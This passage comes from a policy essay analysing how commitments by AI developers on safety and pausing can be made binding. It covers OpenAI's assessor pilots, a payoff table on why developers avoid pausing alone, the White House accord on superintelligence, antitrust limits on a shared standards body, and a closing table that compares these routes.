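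The four projects' scope is a larger problem than their access for anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Zvi notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed work is narrower than METR's proposal. The closest to a check is a follow-on project of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see how test results affect model release decisions.

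The assessors' independence varies too. Zvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI because its findings mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an organisation that a developer might buy isn't an ideal judge of that developer.

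Anthropic's closest equivalent so far is METR's November study of automated research. It had a clear effect, because it contradicted part of Anthropic's public account and came out days before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. But the public version had redactions, and the study covered only one question, not the company's overall conduct. Anthropic's proposal for a policy on outside evaluators is due on 15 December.

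Anthropic and OpenAI could each let their assessment programme end without breaking a law. OpenAI can decline to renew its agreements when the pilots finish, so an assessor who wants to return has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Developers could reduce this pressure by signing agreements for several years and by letting assessors report directly to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee. The assessors can't halt a model themselves, and direct reports would give their findings to OpenAI's committee, which has that power but seems to have no staff to investigate a model.

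### Why each developer waits for the other

Neither a trust nor an evaluator has any influence over a developer's rivals. This matters most for a promise to pause, because a developer that pauses alone may fall behind. The table shows the problem for two developers, A and B. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that developer.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
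| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, because it values the lower risk more than a lead. If B continues, A does better by continuing, since it gets 2 instead of 0. B is in the same position. Both companies prefer a joint pause, but each will pause only if it expects the other to.

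Pausing is better for A only if *p*, the chance that B pauses, is above two-thirds, because A gets 4*p* on average by pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by continuing. This threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If A needed four other developers to pause, and each was independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all four would pause is about 66%, so A would still do slightly better by continuing.

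Verification makes pausing less risky. If A could find out within weeks that B had continued, it could restart before falling far behind. Suppose this raised A's worst result from 0 to 1.5. A would then pause if it thought B was more than one-third likely to pause too.

Companies may also value a lead more than the table assumes. If getting ahead alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by continuing, no matter what the other did. Trust wouldn't help then, but verification still could. If inspectors caught a violation early, the other company would restart and the one that cheated would end up with 2. Cheating would then be worth less than an honest pause as long as inspectors caught more than a third of violations.

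A neutral organisation could inspect each developer's computing records and tell the other developers only whether a large training run was under way, without passing on any company's secrets. Embedded evaluators could do this work, but OpenAI's four agreements don't cover it.

Anthropic's position, that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, fits the table. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it adopted before it became a large business, contains an older and different kind of promise. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start helping it. Keeping this promise would remove a competitor at the most dangerous moment, but OpenAI decides which projects share its values. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to confirm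 that the promise still stands and explain how it would be carried out.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

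The accord's best feature is that it includes even Meta and xAI, which have been less willing than Anthropic or OpenAI to accept outside rules. A developer that hires an auditor is therefore less likely to bear the cost alone. If all the signatories hired auditors with similar powers, these auditors could also provide some of the verification that a joint pause would need.

But the accord covers only how companies check themselves, not whether they slow down. A company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps a worse relationship with the current administration, though the damage to that relationship may be small because the administration opposes strict rules on AI. The accord also has no Chinese signatories.

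The accord has already influenced one developer. OpenAI says its assessor programme supports its commitment under the accord to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. Zvi thinks this is plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. A joint promise can make reluctant companies do more, but it can also give a company that has already promised more a lower standard to meet.

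### A shared standards body and antitrust law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own standards body. It could make safety goals easier to compare by choosing one test for automated research, defining when a safeguard has failed, or setting minimum terms for embedded evaluators. It would then be harder to punish a developer for announcing that it had missed a goal, because its rivals would have to report against the same measure.

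Competition law limits what three large rivals can agree to. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions aren't a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

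Agreeing on a test carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a pause. Courts usually weigh a product standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they are less tolerant if companies use the standard to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court held that they weren't immune from antitrust liability. Three AI developers could face a similar accusation if their standard required protections that only the richest companies could afford, or ruled out models that anyone can download.

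A 2004 law reduces the antitrust risk for standards organisations that have open procedures and a balance of interests, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. A body run by three developers might not qualify. The developers could ask the Department of Justice to state in advance whether it would object to a specific plan. A favourable answer would help, but a state or a private company could still sue.

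The developers could avoid much of the legal risk by having the standards body define the test and publish each developer's results, while each developer decides alone how to respond. But this would not solve the problem in the payoff table, because no developer could count on the others to pause. To agree on timing, they would probably need an exemption granted by Congress or a government order that applied to all of them.

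Antitrust law can also be a convenient excuse, because it doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own conditions for a pause, admitting inspectors or supporting a law that binds everyone. Any member could leave a voluntary standards body when its rules became expensive, unless customers or regulators had started to demand the body's approval.

### The routes compared

The table compares these routes, as they stood in early December 2026, with a framework that a developer merely publishes. The entries for the standards body are estimates of what it could achieve.

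| Route | Cost of breach | Who can see a breach | Flexibility | Reach over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary framework | Reputation and the trust of staff | Mostly staff | High: the developer can rewrite it | None |
| Anthropic's public benefit form and trust | Directors may lose their seats; stockholders may sue, with little chance of winning | Trustees, if they ask the right questions | High: the board can change safety goals | None |
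| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | A halted release; possible action by two attorneys general | The committee, if managers inform it | Moderate: the committee can adapt its demands, but OpenAI can't freely drop its concessions | None |
| Embedded evaluators | A critical public report | Assessors, within the agreed scope | High: short agreements can expire or expand | None, unless rivals admit evaluators too |
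| White House accord | Reputation and political goodwill | External auditors, if companies give them enough access | High: it has no legal force | Six US companies |
| Developers' standards body | Loss of membership or approval | Anyone, if it publishes results | Moderate: members have to agree on changes | Members only, within antitrust limits |
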